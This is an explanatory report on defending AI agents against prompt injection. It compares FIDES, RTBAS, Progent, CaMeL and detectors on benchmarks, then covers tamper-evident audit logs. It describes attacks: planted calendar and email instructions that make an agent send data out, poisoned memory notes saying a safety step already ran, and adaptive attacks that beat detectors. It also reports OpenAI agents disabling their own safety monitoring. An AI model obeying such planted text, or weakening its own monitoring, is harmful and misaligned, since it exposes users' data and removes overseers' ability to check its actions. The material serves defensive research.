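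Some tasks require the main model to learn something about the hidden text. For these tasks, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. For example, the quarantined model could answer whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker might cause a false "yes", but could not use that answer to pass instructions to the main model. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few AgentDojo tasks need it.

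FIDES guarantees that data does not flow directly to places its policy forbids. This guarantee does not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools or the timing of its calls. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after a call that might read private data. FIDES also depends on correct labels, and treats the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted.

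The next table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o and one fixed attack. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed when there is no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
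| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped the attacks in both kinds of agent, and FIDES completed more tasks under them. Averaged over the four settings, it completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules and 84% for an ordinary agent without rules.

Some of that loss was deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks to such errors.

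The test may understate the work of assigning labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, so it must work out which fields outsiders can write to. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so forgetting a label would remove the protection.

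### RTBAS: asking only when the labels conflict

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same spread of labels without a fixed plan or a quarantined model. Before each step, a screener selects the parts of the conversation that the step depends on. RTBAS hides any unselected part that has a stricter label, and the next tool call inherits only the labels of the selected parts. If the policy does not allow a call with those labels, RTBAS asks the user.

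The screener is either a language model or a small classifier that uses attention weights. Its mistakes can deprive the agent of information or cause needless questions, but they should not let untrusted text influence an action unnoticed, because the agent cannot read what RTBAS hides.

Any summary of the outsider's email depends on untrusted text. If the policy protected the manager's inbox from such text, RTBAS would ask Emma before sending the summary, even if no email contained an attack.

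On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language model as the screener and by 7.4% with the classifier. The test had no user to answer questions, so RTBAS blocked doubtful calls. With a real user, some of those tasks could have been completed. The Slack tasks were affected most, with completion rates of 22% and 33%, because they often involve reading a website and acting on its content. In one office case, RTBAS failed to track a possible injection because it appeared in text labelled as the user's own.

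Zhong and colleagues also measured how often the system would interrupt users in 37 tasks involving private data. The language-model screener asked for unnecessary confirmation in 8% of the tasks, compared with 30% for a system that asked before every tool call. However, the screener failed to ask for necessary confirmation in 11% of the tasks.

### Progent: a written list of permitted calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to individual tool calls. A Progent policy lists the tools an agent may use and the argument values it may give them. For Emma's request, the policy could allow the agent to read the three latest emails and send messages only to her manager. Progent would block a message to the outsider and return an explanation, but the agent could still send the summary. Claude Code uses language models to judge actions, whereas Progent uses ordinary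 code, so persuasive wording in the email cannot affect its decision.

Organisations can write permanent rules, but few people would write a new policy for every request. A language model therefore drafts the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before any tool output arrives. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. For example, if Emma asked the agent to do a task a colleague had emailed her, the initial policy might allow the agent only to read the email.

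A separate program then checks each proposed change with an SMT solver, a tool that determines whether logical conditions can hold together. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one would allow. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy adds no permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval from a person or a standing rule. An attacker may mislead the model into proposing permission to forward the budget file, but the permission cannot take effect unnoticed. The developers call this property monotonic confinement.

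This guarantee concerns only the growth of permissions. It does not show that the first policy was suitable or that the person approving a change was careful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Progent also checks an argument's value but not its source, so if the policy allows any recipient, an address planted in an email will pass.

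Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% and preserved task completion. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

The main tests simulated a careless user by approving every request for new permissions. The 1.0% rate therefore mainly reflects how well the language model wrote policies, and the formal guarantee contributed little. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and review by a security-conscious person reduced it to zero. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so this review would interrupt users less often than a prompt before every action.

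### A small reproduction of the Progent test

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both ran the agent and wrote its policies. They combined the first eight user tasks from each of three settings with all the attacker goals in that setting, and ran the test three times. Besides AgentDojo's standard attack, they tried a hand-written adaptive attack meant to make the policy-writing model permit the harmful call.

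| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean task completion under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack was less successful than the standard one, possibly because the wording aimed at the policy-writing model was less persuasive to the agent. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The samples are also small. With AgentDojo's original attacker goals, eight tasks give 72 banking cases and 40 Slack cases per run. The adaptive attack had about one more success than the standard attack in banking and three fewer on Slack.

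The office result is weak evidence about Progent because the undefended agent also resisted every attack there. In one case, the user asked how many appointments there were on 15 May, as Emma did. The agent read a planted instruction in an event description, ignored it and answered the question. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that small models tend to stick to the user's question when a task only involves reading.

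In this test, Progent reduced task completion under attack by 18 percentage points and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The original Progent paper used GPT-4o to write the policies and found no comparable loss, so the small model's policies may have been too restrictive.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that they ran one small test of one defence, with a weak model and a single style of attack. They did not try attacks optimised with access to the model's weights or attacks that use only permitted actions. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, but they say their result does not establish that such defences are harder to defeat.

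### Does someone have to recognise the attack?

An opinion article published by O'Reilly argues for fixed rules. Checking whether a payment exceeds a limit has a definite answer, whereas recognising disguised instructions is an open-ended problem because attackers can keep inventing new disguises. If a purchasing agent may approve invoices only up to $50,000, no planted text can get a $1.2 million invoice through the check.

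However, someone still has to decide what to permit. A spending limit applies to every request, but the right recipient for Emma's budget file depends on what she is trying to do. Progent often uses a language model to make this decision, which brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules were supposed to remove. The O'Reilly article acknowledges that rules cannot determine things such as whether an email is phishing, and recommends limiting the possible damage in those cases.

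Rules can also become outdated. The article describes an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce platform that could send stolen data to a domain on the company's trusted list. The domain's registration had expired, and researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

Detection needs no list of permitted actions, and it can alert an operator to an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) notes that detection results can also help with recovery and forensic analysis. CaMeL could ignore the request to forward Emma's file without raising an alarm, and nobody would learn that the sender was trying to steal data. Running a detector alongside it, as some products do, would fill this gap, although Liu showed how much detectors' accuracy varies between kinds of tool output.

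### When the attacker adapts

An attacker can improve their odds against a defence that depends on a model's judgement by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, against adaptive attacks on coding agents. The chance of at least one success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repetition does not help in the same way against a fixed rule, which returns the same result for the same call every time. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy permits or corrupt the process that produces the policy.

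Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the twelve defences they attacked, but they did not test CaMeL, FIDES or Progent. *AutoDojo* tested detectors and preventive designs against the same adaptive attacker, a language model that revised each planted text over six rounds using only the success rates of earlier versions. The table shows attack success rates for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
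|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.3–87.5%, depending on the kind of task | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious outputs | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detects suspicious outputs | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans permitted calls and judges instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Checks calls against a policy | at most 11% for any kind of task | 7.7% |

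PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time but let more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeed. DRIFT and Progent resisted the adaptive attacks better. DRIFT's attack success rate still more than doubled between the fixed and adaptive attacks, which *AutoDojo* links to its use of a language model to judge instructions in tool outputs. CaMeL's protection does not depend on how an instruction is worded, provided that its policies are correct.

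Detectors were especially weak when the user left the choice of action to outside content. Adaptive attacks against the detector PIGuard succeeded 54.2% of the time on such tasks and 17.3% of the time on fully specified ones. Against Progent and DRIFT, they succeeded at most 11% of the time on every kind of task. On many open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data, which stopped the attacker but could also prevent the agent from doing what the user wanted.

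This is the best available evidence that prevention resists adaptive attacks better than detection, but the attacker was fairly weak, with six rounds and no knowledge of which defence it faced. Progent's developers tried three adaptive attacks and found that they succeeded only slightly more often. Nobody has yet tested these designs against the sustained, expert attacks that broke the detectors. Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in prevention is premature because the detectors also looked strong before stronger attackers tested them.

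### False alarms and blocked tasks

Detectors interrupt harmless work when they mistake ordinary text for an attack, and preventive designs do so when a legitimate task requires something the policy forbids. In *AutoDojo*'s tests without an attack, the detectors PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. Progent reduced completion by at most 7 percentage points, while DRIFT reduced it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced completion the most on four of the five models.

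Prevention therefore does not always lose fewer completed tasks than detection, and a loss measured on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Progent preserved task completion in its developers' tests, but agents using it completed far fewer of the AgentDyn tasks. These tasks offer an average of 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and take about seven steps instead of three or four. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to how difficult it is to write accurate policies for so many tools.

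Detectors did no better on AgentDyn. PIGuard and ProtectAI could not reliably distinguish attacks from its helpful instructions, such as a message telling the user to log in before paying, and agents using these detectors completed almost no tasks. Prompt Guard 2 was less disruptive but did not stop enough attacks. Li and colleagues considered almost none of the ten defences they studied ready for practical use.

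Defenders of strict rules can reply that some blocked tasks are unsafe, such as following whatever instructions a website contains. Letting the user confirm each action makes such tasks possible again, but it also brings back the approval fatigue seen with Claude Code. Still, a blocked task usually results from a particular permission that someone can review, whereas a detector's false alarm may have no clear cause.

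Measuring task completion also misses some of the damage that defences do. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could handle planted instructions as ordinary text, for example by translating them without obeying them. The most secure defences resisted 99.3% of the attacks but processed the text faithfully in only 71.0–73.9% of cases. Many defences had suppressed the untrusted text. If Emma needed a complete translation of the outsider's email, leaving out the request to forward the file would also be an error.

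### Adding a defence to an existing agent

Detectors are usually the easiest defence to install, but Progent is almost as easy. Developers can add it to an agent with a few lines of code, or users can route the agent's connections through a Progent proxy without changing the agent. The proxy is easier to install but protects less completely, because it cannot check tools built into the agent.

FIDES replaces the part of the agent that plans its steps, and someone has to label the data each tool returns. CaMeL needs its own interpreter and policies for each application, which also makes it hard to compare with other defences. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one benchmark because the benchmark's generic model connection could not reproduce it faithfully.

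Narisetty and colleagues cite Progent's proxy as evidence that adding prevention to existing agents is no longer the main obstacle. That is true for rules about tool names and arguments, but less clear for rules about where a value came from. Because a proxy runs outside the agent, it can observe an email going into the model and an address coming out, but not how the model got from one to the other. Whether a proxy can track provenance without access to the model is still an open question.

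### Harms that need no forbidden action

None of these designs would ensure that Emma's manager receives an accurate summary. The outsider's email could make the summarising model leave out an important message or misstate the budget, even though every tool call would be one that Emma requested. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that planted text could even produce an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted message content as well, but that would prevent the agent from sending any summary of an outsider's email.

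The reported success rates leave out many attacks that only change the agent's text output. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude these attacks, and Costa and colleagues did not count them when they reported zero successful attacks on FIDES. Progent's developers removed two AgentDojo attacks that led an agent to recommend a different hotel, arguing that someone who controls the hotel information could mislead a person too. This limit is reasonable for a system that controls tool calls, but users would still get a bad recommendation.

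An agent can also make a poor decision while following its security policy. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if any bank transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid an untrusted description from the main model, which saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password. No forbidden information flow occurred, but the hidden description might have explained the payment.

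Emma's manager might receive a summary that presents the outsider's request as routine, and forward the budget file personally. The agent's permissions would not prevent this, because the manager does not act through the agent. A detector might, because it can examine text that never leads to a forbidden action, but in practice detectors often miss false claims that contain no instruction.

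## What an agent's audit log records and when it can be trusted

If Emma's manager forwards the budget file after reading a misleading summary, the company's mail server will show an ordinary message from an authorised employee. An investigator can't connect that message to the outsider's email without the email as the summarising model received it and the summary the model wrote. An audit log can supply both if the software recorded them and nobody could have changed them unnoticed.

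### What a useful record holds

The table uses Emma's earlier request, in which a planted calendar instruction led the agent to send an unwanted email.

| Content of the log | What it shows in Emma's case |
|---|---|
| The user's request, as the user sent it | Emma asked for a count and a summary, not for an email |
| Each tool output, as the agent received it | The planted sentence, even if its author later deletes it from the calendar |
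| Each proposed call, with its arguments and result | The recipient and text of the email, and whether the agent sent it |
| Detector scores, thresholds and responses | Whether the detector missed the sentence or the harness ignored a flag |
| Decisions by action checks and people | Who or what allowed the email |
| Permissions and identities | Which agent acted, through whose account and within what limits |
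| Versions of the model, harness, tools and rules | Which configuration produced the mistake |
| Times and sequence numbers | That the agent read the calendar before it proposed the email |

An audit log has to take the user's request directly from the user interface, because a message labelled "user" in the prompt may not come from the user. In a Claude Code subagent's session, for example, the main agent's assignment has that label, so a log that relied on it would record the assignment as the user's words.

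A tool output can also differ from what the agent read, because the harness may have shortened it, removed a suspicious passage or withheld the whole output. When the two differ, the log needs to include both. An investigator who sees only the original may conclude that the agent read a sentence it never received, while the cleaned version alone lacks the evidence of the attack.

The log should record the detector's version and threshold with each score, because the score is hard to interpret without them. Liu found that some detectors gave harmless confirmations the same scores as attacks, so a high score alone is weak evidence of an attack. The log should also include calls that a check blocked, because they can give early warning.

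According to Microsoft's documentation, each audit record for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, identifies the user, the time and the application. The record also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, with the type of access, whether it succeeded and any policy that restricted it. One field shows whether Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection in each resource, and another marks user prompts intended to make the model break its rules. The record can also include the versions of the agent, the model and the plugins.

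These fields would let an administrator find a document that triggered an alarm. But the documentation lists no detector score, so the record would not show how close other documents came to triggering one. The record also identifies the prompt and the response by number but doesn't include their text. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a separate set of compliance records in the user's mailbox, which contain the full response in encoded form and a list of the files Copilot consulted. An investigator may therefore need both sets of records to reconstruct a conversation.

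### Where software makes the records

The harness can log an agent's decisions, but other systems see parts of its activity that the harness does not.

| Place | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software (the harness) | Prompts, model outputs, detector results, decisions and tool calls | What a script does once it is running |
| Tool server | Calls that reach it, the account behind them and the data it returns | The user's request, blocked calls and the agent's other tools |
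| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made | The purpose of an action and its effects on other computers |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Local actions and the content of encrypted traffic |
| Model provider | The prompts it receives and the outputs it returns | Whether the harness ran a proposed call |

If planted text leads a coding agent to write and run a script that copies a private file to an outside server, the harness may record only the command that started the script. The operating system can record that the script opened the file and made a connection, and the network can record the destination and the amount of data. The tool server records nothing, because the script does not use it. The boundary monitor in *Kairos* addresses this gap in the harness and tool server logs.

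For Emma's unwanted email, the situation is reversed. The mail server precisely records the message, its recipient and the time. The operating system may show only an encrypted connection to that server, which looks the same for a legitimate email. Only the harness holds the calendar entry, the proposed call and the request together.

Records from different places are more useful if they share a task identifier, since matching them by time becomes unreliable when an agent makes many calls at once. Such records also fail separately, so a fault in the harness need not affect the mail server's log, whereas two records that the harness makes from the same data can both be wrong.

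Model providers have begun to make agent records easier to collect. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a public beta in October 2026 that sends records of Claude-based agents to the monitoring tools developers already use. The beta covers direct calls to the models, agents that Anthropic hosts and applications built with its software development kits.

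### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Anthropic's export uses OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own activity. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. Spans from the same task form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that an agent's top-level span covers the whole run and contains a "chat" span for each model call and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call.

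Without an attack, Emma's request would produce a chat span for the proposed call, a tool span for the calendar function and a chat span for the answer. The planted instruction would add a tool span for the email function and another chat span. Even if the trace contained none of the text involved, it would show that an email function ran.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a tool span to record the type of operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. It recommends including the tool's name and, where available, its type, its description and an identifier for the call. The arguments and result are optional, and developers have to turn them on. Spans for model calls must include the provider's name, and they have separate fields for the model's name and the token counts. The prompts, responses and developer's instructions are also optional.

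The conventions remain unfinished. According to Rubin Lake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, the project moved them in June 2026 from its main collection to a separate one, which had no numbered release at the time. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only directs readers to the new location. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, writes that everything there was still marked "Development" on 4 December 2026, so attribute names can still change. Developers can update a live dashboard quickly, but an audit log may cover several years, and searching it for a field's new name would miss entries recorded under the old one.

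Logs can also use the same field name for different things. Under the conventions, the input token count includes tokens that the provider has stored from earlier requests. OpenAI's count includes these tokens, but Anthropic's leaves them out. Holloran points out that software that copies each provider's number into the same field therefore produces figures that can't be compared.

The conventions mainly serve developers who want to know why an application is slow, expensive or broken. TinyFish argues in a company newsletter that auditors need different information. The attributes identify the agent by name, number and version, but not the person who authorised it to act or the limits that person set. The version from before the move also lists no tool-call attribute for a detector score, an approval or an action check's decision. Developers can add their own attributes, but then they lose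 some of the benefit of a standard.

Another difference between troubleshooting and auditing is sampling. Monitoring systems often keep only some traces to save money, and the conventions specify which attributes should be available at the start of a span for making that selection. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but a sampled audit log could omit the one task that an attacker interfered with.

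Products also differ in what they export. According to OpenTelemetry, VS Code Copilot exports traces, measurements and individual events, Codex exports events and measurements, and Claude Code exports events and measurements, with traces in beta. For other agents, developers may have to add the records themselves. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026) describes this as substantial work for each framework, because developers have to find suitable places in the code, match its operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it up to date. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing it.

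### Full content and privacy

By default, an OpenTelemetry trace of Emma's task would not include the calendar entry, the planted sentence or the recipient of the email. The project advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user chooses to. This data is often sensitive and large and can be expensive to store, and the staff who monitor an application may have no right to read its users' data. Holloran adds that access controls are probably looser at a company that stores traces than on the application's database.

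These are sound reasons, but someone investigating a prompt injection needs the omitted text. Without it, they can't tell whether an email function that ran after a calendar function is suspicious or whether the user asked for both.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle the conflict. An application can record no content, which is the default. It can put the content in the spans, which suits test environments and systems whose storage complies with privacy law. Or it can store the content separately and put only references in the spans. The project recommends the third for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, because access to the content can be controlled separately. Most staff could then see which tools ran, while only investigators could open Emma's calendar. The component that uploads the content should run even for traces that the sampler discards, to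 avoid one of the gaps that sampling leaves.

Separate storage also creates problems. The version of the conventions before the move did not yet define a common format for references, so investigators using one product might be unable to follow references created by another. A reference is also useless once the content it points to is deleted, so the two stores need compatible retention periods.

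The conventions also let software filter or shorten messages, and let the upload component change them before the software records them. This can protect passwords and personal details, but the stored text may then differ from what the model received. For example, cutting long messages at a fixed length could remove a planted sentence near the end of a web page. If the log marks each omission, the investigator at least knows that something is missing.

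Keeping more records can also create legal risk. Office 365 IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's point that if a log shows Copilot opened certain files while answering a question, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as potentially relevant, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search. Storage periods and prices also matter. Microsoft keeps its audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days and charges customers by the number of records.

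### File reads missing from Copilot's audit log

Even a log with well-chosen fields is of little use if the software does not fill them in. In July 2025, Zack Korman was testing a product for the security training company Pistachio. The product relied on Microsoft's audit log, and he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had read it. Korman recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he could reproduce the problem at will by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it.

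An employee about to leave for a competitor could have used Copilot to read confidential files without leaving the usual trace, and without breaking into anything or altering the log. It could also happen by accident, as it did to Korman.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on 4 July. His account and the report in heise's *AI assistant* give the following sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
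| August 2024 | Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the problem at the Black Hat conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman discovers it independently and reports it |
| 7 July 2025 | Microsoft marks the report as "reproducing" |
| 10 July 2025 | Korman notices that Copilot's behaviour has changed |
| 2 August 2025 | Microsoft tells him that a full fix will arrive on 17 August |
| 14 August 2025 | Microsoft tells him that it does not plan to inform customers |
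| 19 August 2025 | Korman publishes his account |

Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier that lets organisations track a vulnerability. It first said customers did not need to act because the fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that Microsoft's policy provided for identifiers in such cases. Microsoft then replied that it had rated the problem "important", one level below the "critical" rating that the policy required.

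The automatic fix protected later records but could not restore the earlier ones. Korman argues that customers needed to know this, because some rely on the log to investigate incidents, give evidence in court or comply with health privacy law. Without a notice, an organisation searching its records from early 2025 would have no reason to doubt an empty result. Microsoft's side of the exchange is known mainly through Korman, and neither he nor heise gives the number of missing records. Bargury's earlier talk confirms that the problem was not limited to one customer or one month.

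After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and the audit record listed the files that Copilot had read. The same article says that before the fix, the log contained an event for the conversation but not the file's name, whereas Korman writes that the log was empty. An event would show an investigator that someone had used Copilot at a certain time, but a search for the file's name would still find nothing.

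On either account, the record was missing or incomplete from the start, not altered later. An investigator can detect an alteration by comparing a record with an earlier copy or with a cryptographic value computed from the original, but a record that never existed leaves nothing to compare. Finding the gap requires another source, such as a separate log on the file server. Microsoft's audit log does not list Copilot's reads as ordinary file-access events, because the user did not open the file directly. Korman considers that design correct, but it meant that the faulty Copilot record had no matching file-access event.

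### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. It uses a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a short value. Changing even one character of the text produces a different value, and finding another text with the same value is practically impossible. If rᵢ is the i-th record and || means joining two pieces of text, each new value is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ),

with a fixed starting value h₀. Each value therefore depends on its own record and on every record before it.

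Suppose r₁ is Emma's request, r₂ is the calendar output and r₃ is the call that sent the email. If someone later deletes the planted sentence from r₂, recalculating the chain gives different values for h₂ and h₃. The same happens if someone removes r₂ or changes the order of the records. An investigator with a trustworthy copy of h₃ can check all three records by recalculating the chain.

The copy is essential because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every value after the change, making the new chain consistent. They could also delete r₃ and h₃ from the end, and the first two records would still form a valid chain. Detecting these changes requires a value stored elsewhere or a secret key.

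Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved part of this problem with a key that changes after every record. They also published the work in a journal, as Schneier and Kelsey (1999), *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. The formula above is a simplified version of their chain. In their scheme, the logging machine and a separate trusted machine share a first key, A₀. For each record Dⱼ of type Wⱼ, the logging machine does the following:

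1. It derives an encryption key from Aⱼ and Wⱼ, and uses it to encrypt the record, which gives E(Dⱼ).
2. It extends the chain with Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, E(Dⱼ), Wⱼ).
3. It computes an authentication code Zⱼ from Yⱼ and Aⱼ. Nobody can produce this code without Aⱼ.
4. It hashes Aⱼ to obtain the next key, Aⱼ₊₁, and permanently deletes Aⱼ.

An attacker who takes over the machine after record t finds only the key Aₜ₊₁. Hash functions cannot practically be reversed, so the attacker cannot recover the earlier keys, read the earlier records or forge their codes. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can calculate every later key and check the log.

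The attacker can still delete records, but the trusted machine will notice the next time it receives the log. The logging machine registers each new log with the trusted machine at the start, so an attacker cannot hide that a log existed by deleting the whole file. It also writes a closing record and then deletes the last key, so an attacker cannot pass off a shortened log as complete.

The scheme could also reduce the conflict between keeping full records and protecting privacy. The chain covers the encrypted text, so an auditor can verify the chain without being able to read the records. The trusted machine can give the auditor keys for only certain types of record. In an agent's log, an auditor could read the tool calls and approvals, and confirm that nobody had changed the tool outputs, without reading Emma's calendar.

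Schneier and Kelsey say that no method can protect records written after an attacker has taken control, because the machine will write whatever the attacker wants. They also say that cryptography can reveal deletion but not prevent it. Prevention requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. If the machine has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine, it can send each record there as it is created, and the elaborate keys become unnecessary. Many agents that work through online services have such a connection.

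A hash chain would not have revealed the fault in Copilot's log. The software would have added each incomplete record to the chain, and every check would have passed. Numbering the records would not have helped either, because software numbers only the records it writes. In an email quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey says that cryptographic logs work only if the machine is honest when it writes them. The Copilot case shows that the machine must also be free of relevant faults.

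### Keeping the log out of the agent's control

An agent with access to a computer's files may be able to edit its log, change the logging settings or stop the program that writes the records, and an attacker can plant an instruction to do any of these. The log is most important when the agent has followed such an instruction, so its reliability cannot depend on the agent's behaviour. The risk also exists without prompt injection. OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

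The harness or another program outside the agent's control should therefore write the records and send them to storage that the agent has no permission to change. The agent's own account of its work can go into the log as one of its outputs, but it is not evidence that the work took place.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) shows what can happen when an agent relies on such accounts. An attacker who can write to the memory an agent keeps between steps, for example through a compromised plugin, adds a false note that a required safety step has already taken place. The agent reads the note as part of its own history and skips the step. The note contains no command, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording may miss it.

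Their defence, PoEM, keeps a separate record of the safety steps that the agent has actually carried out. Only the trusted code that runs the agent's actions can write to it. Each entry contains the action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ and the step number sᵢ, along with an authentication code computed with a secret key k:

mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ || xᵢ || sᵢ || mᵢ₋₁).

HMAC is a standard way to combine a hash function with a key. Each entry's code is computed using mᵢ₋₁, the code of the previous entry, so the entries form a chain. When the agent tries to skip a safety step, PoEM verifies the chain, then looks for an entry with the same action and subject. If the chain is damaged or has no such entry, the step has to run.

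Rahman and Kim tested this on three simulated agents that entered medical records, answered questions and made purchases. The next table gives the results for notes they reworded to evade SENTINEL, an existing filter.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | With SENTINEL | With PoEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 294 of 300 | 297 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
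| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

PoEM never forced the agent to repeat a step it had really completed, whereas SENTINEL did so in a third to a half of such cases. In a related test, the researchers gave each note a digital signature from the program that wrote it. This stopped almost no attacks, because a signature shows which program wrote a note but not whether the note is true. The compromised plugin was authorised to write notes, so its false ones had valid signatures.

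Both the chain and the match between subjects were necessary, because a simpler version that checked only whether the step had ever run accepted a forged entry and an entry about a different subject. With 1,000 entries, a check took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a call to the model. The researchers measured the check time with the record in working memory, and permanent storage would add some delay.

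The models are old, and the perfect results follow largely from the design, because an attacker who cannot write to the record or trigger the real step cannot satisfy the check. Rahman and Kim note that the protection fails if the attacker obtains the key or can call the trusted code. It also covers only the decisions that developers have connected to it, and an old entry can justify skipping a step even after the underlying data has changed.

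PoEM's record is also much narrower than an audit log. It shows that a validation ran for a certain source, but not the result or what the agent had read. For example, it could show that the agent asked Emma before sending an email, but not what led the agent to send it.

### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include some systems used in recruitment, credit and law enforcement, as well as safety components of regulated products. An agent that screens job applications would normally be covered, but one that counts Emma's appointments would not.

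Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and allow the organisation using the system to monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. For other systems, it does not specify whether the log must contain full tool outputs, detector scores or approvals, and it does not mention hash chains.

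Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, particularly law on personal data. A planted instruction can remain in an agent's memory for more than six months, so the legal minimum may be too short for some investigations.

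These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives more technical detail in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a general catalogue that federal agencies must use and many companies follow voluntarily. It calls for audit records that establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the people or systems involved. Organisations should protect the records from unauthorised changes and deletion, and arrange for an alert when logging fails. For systems that need stronger protection, the catalogue also calls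 for storing the records on a physically separate system and protecting them cryptographically. Organisations can also choose to limit the personal information in the records.

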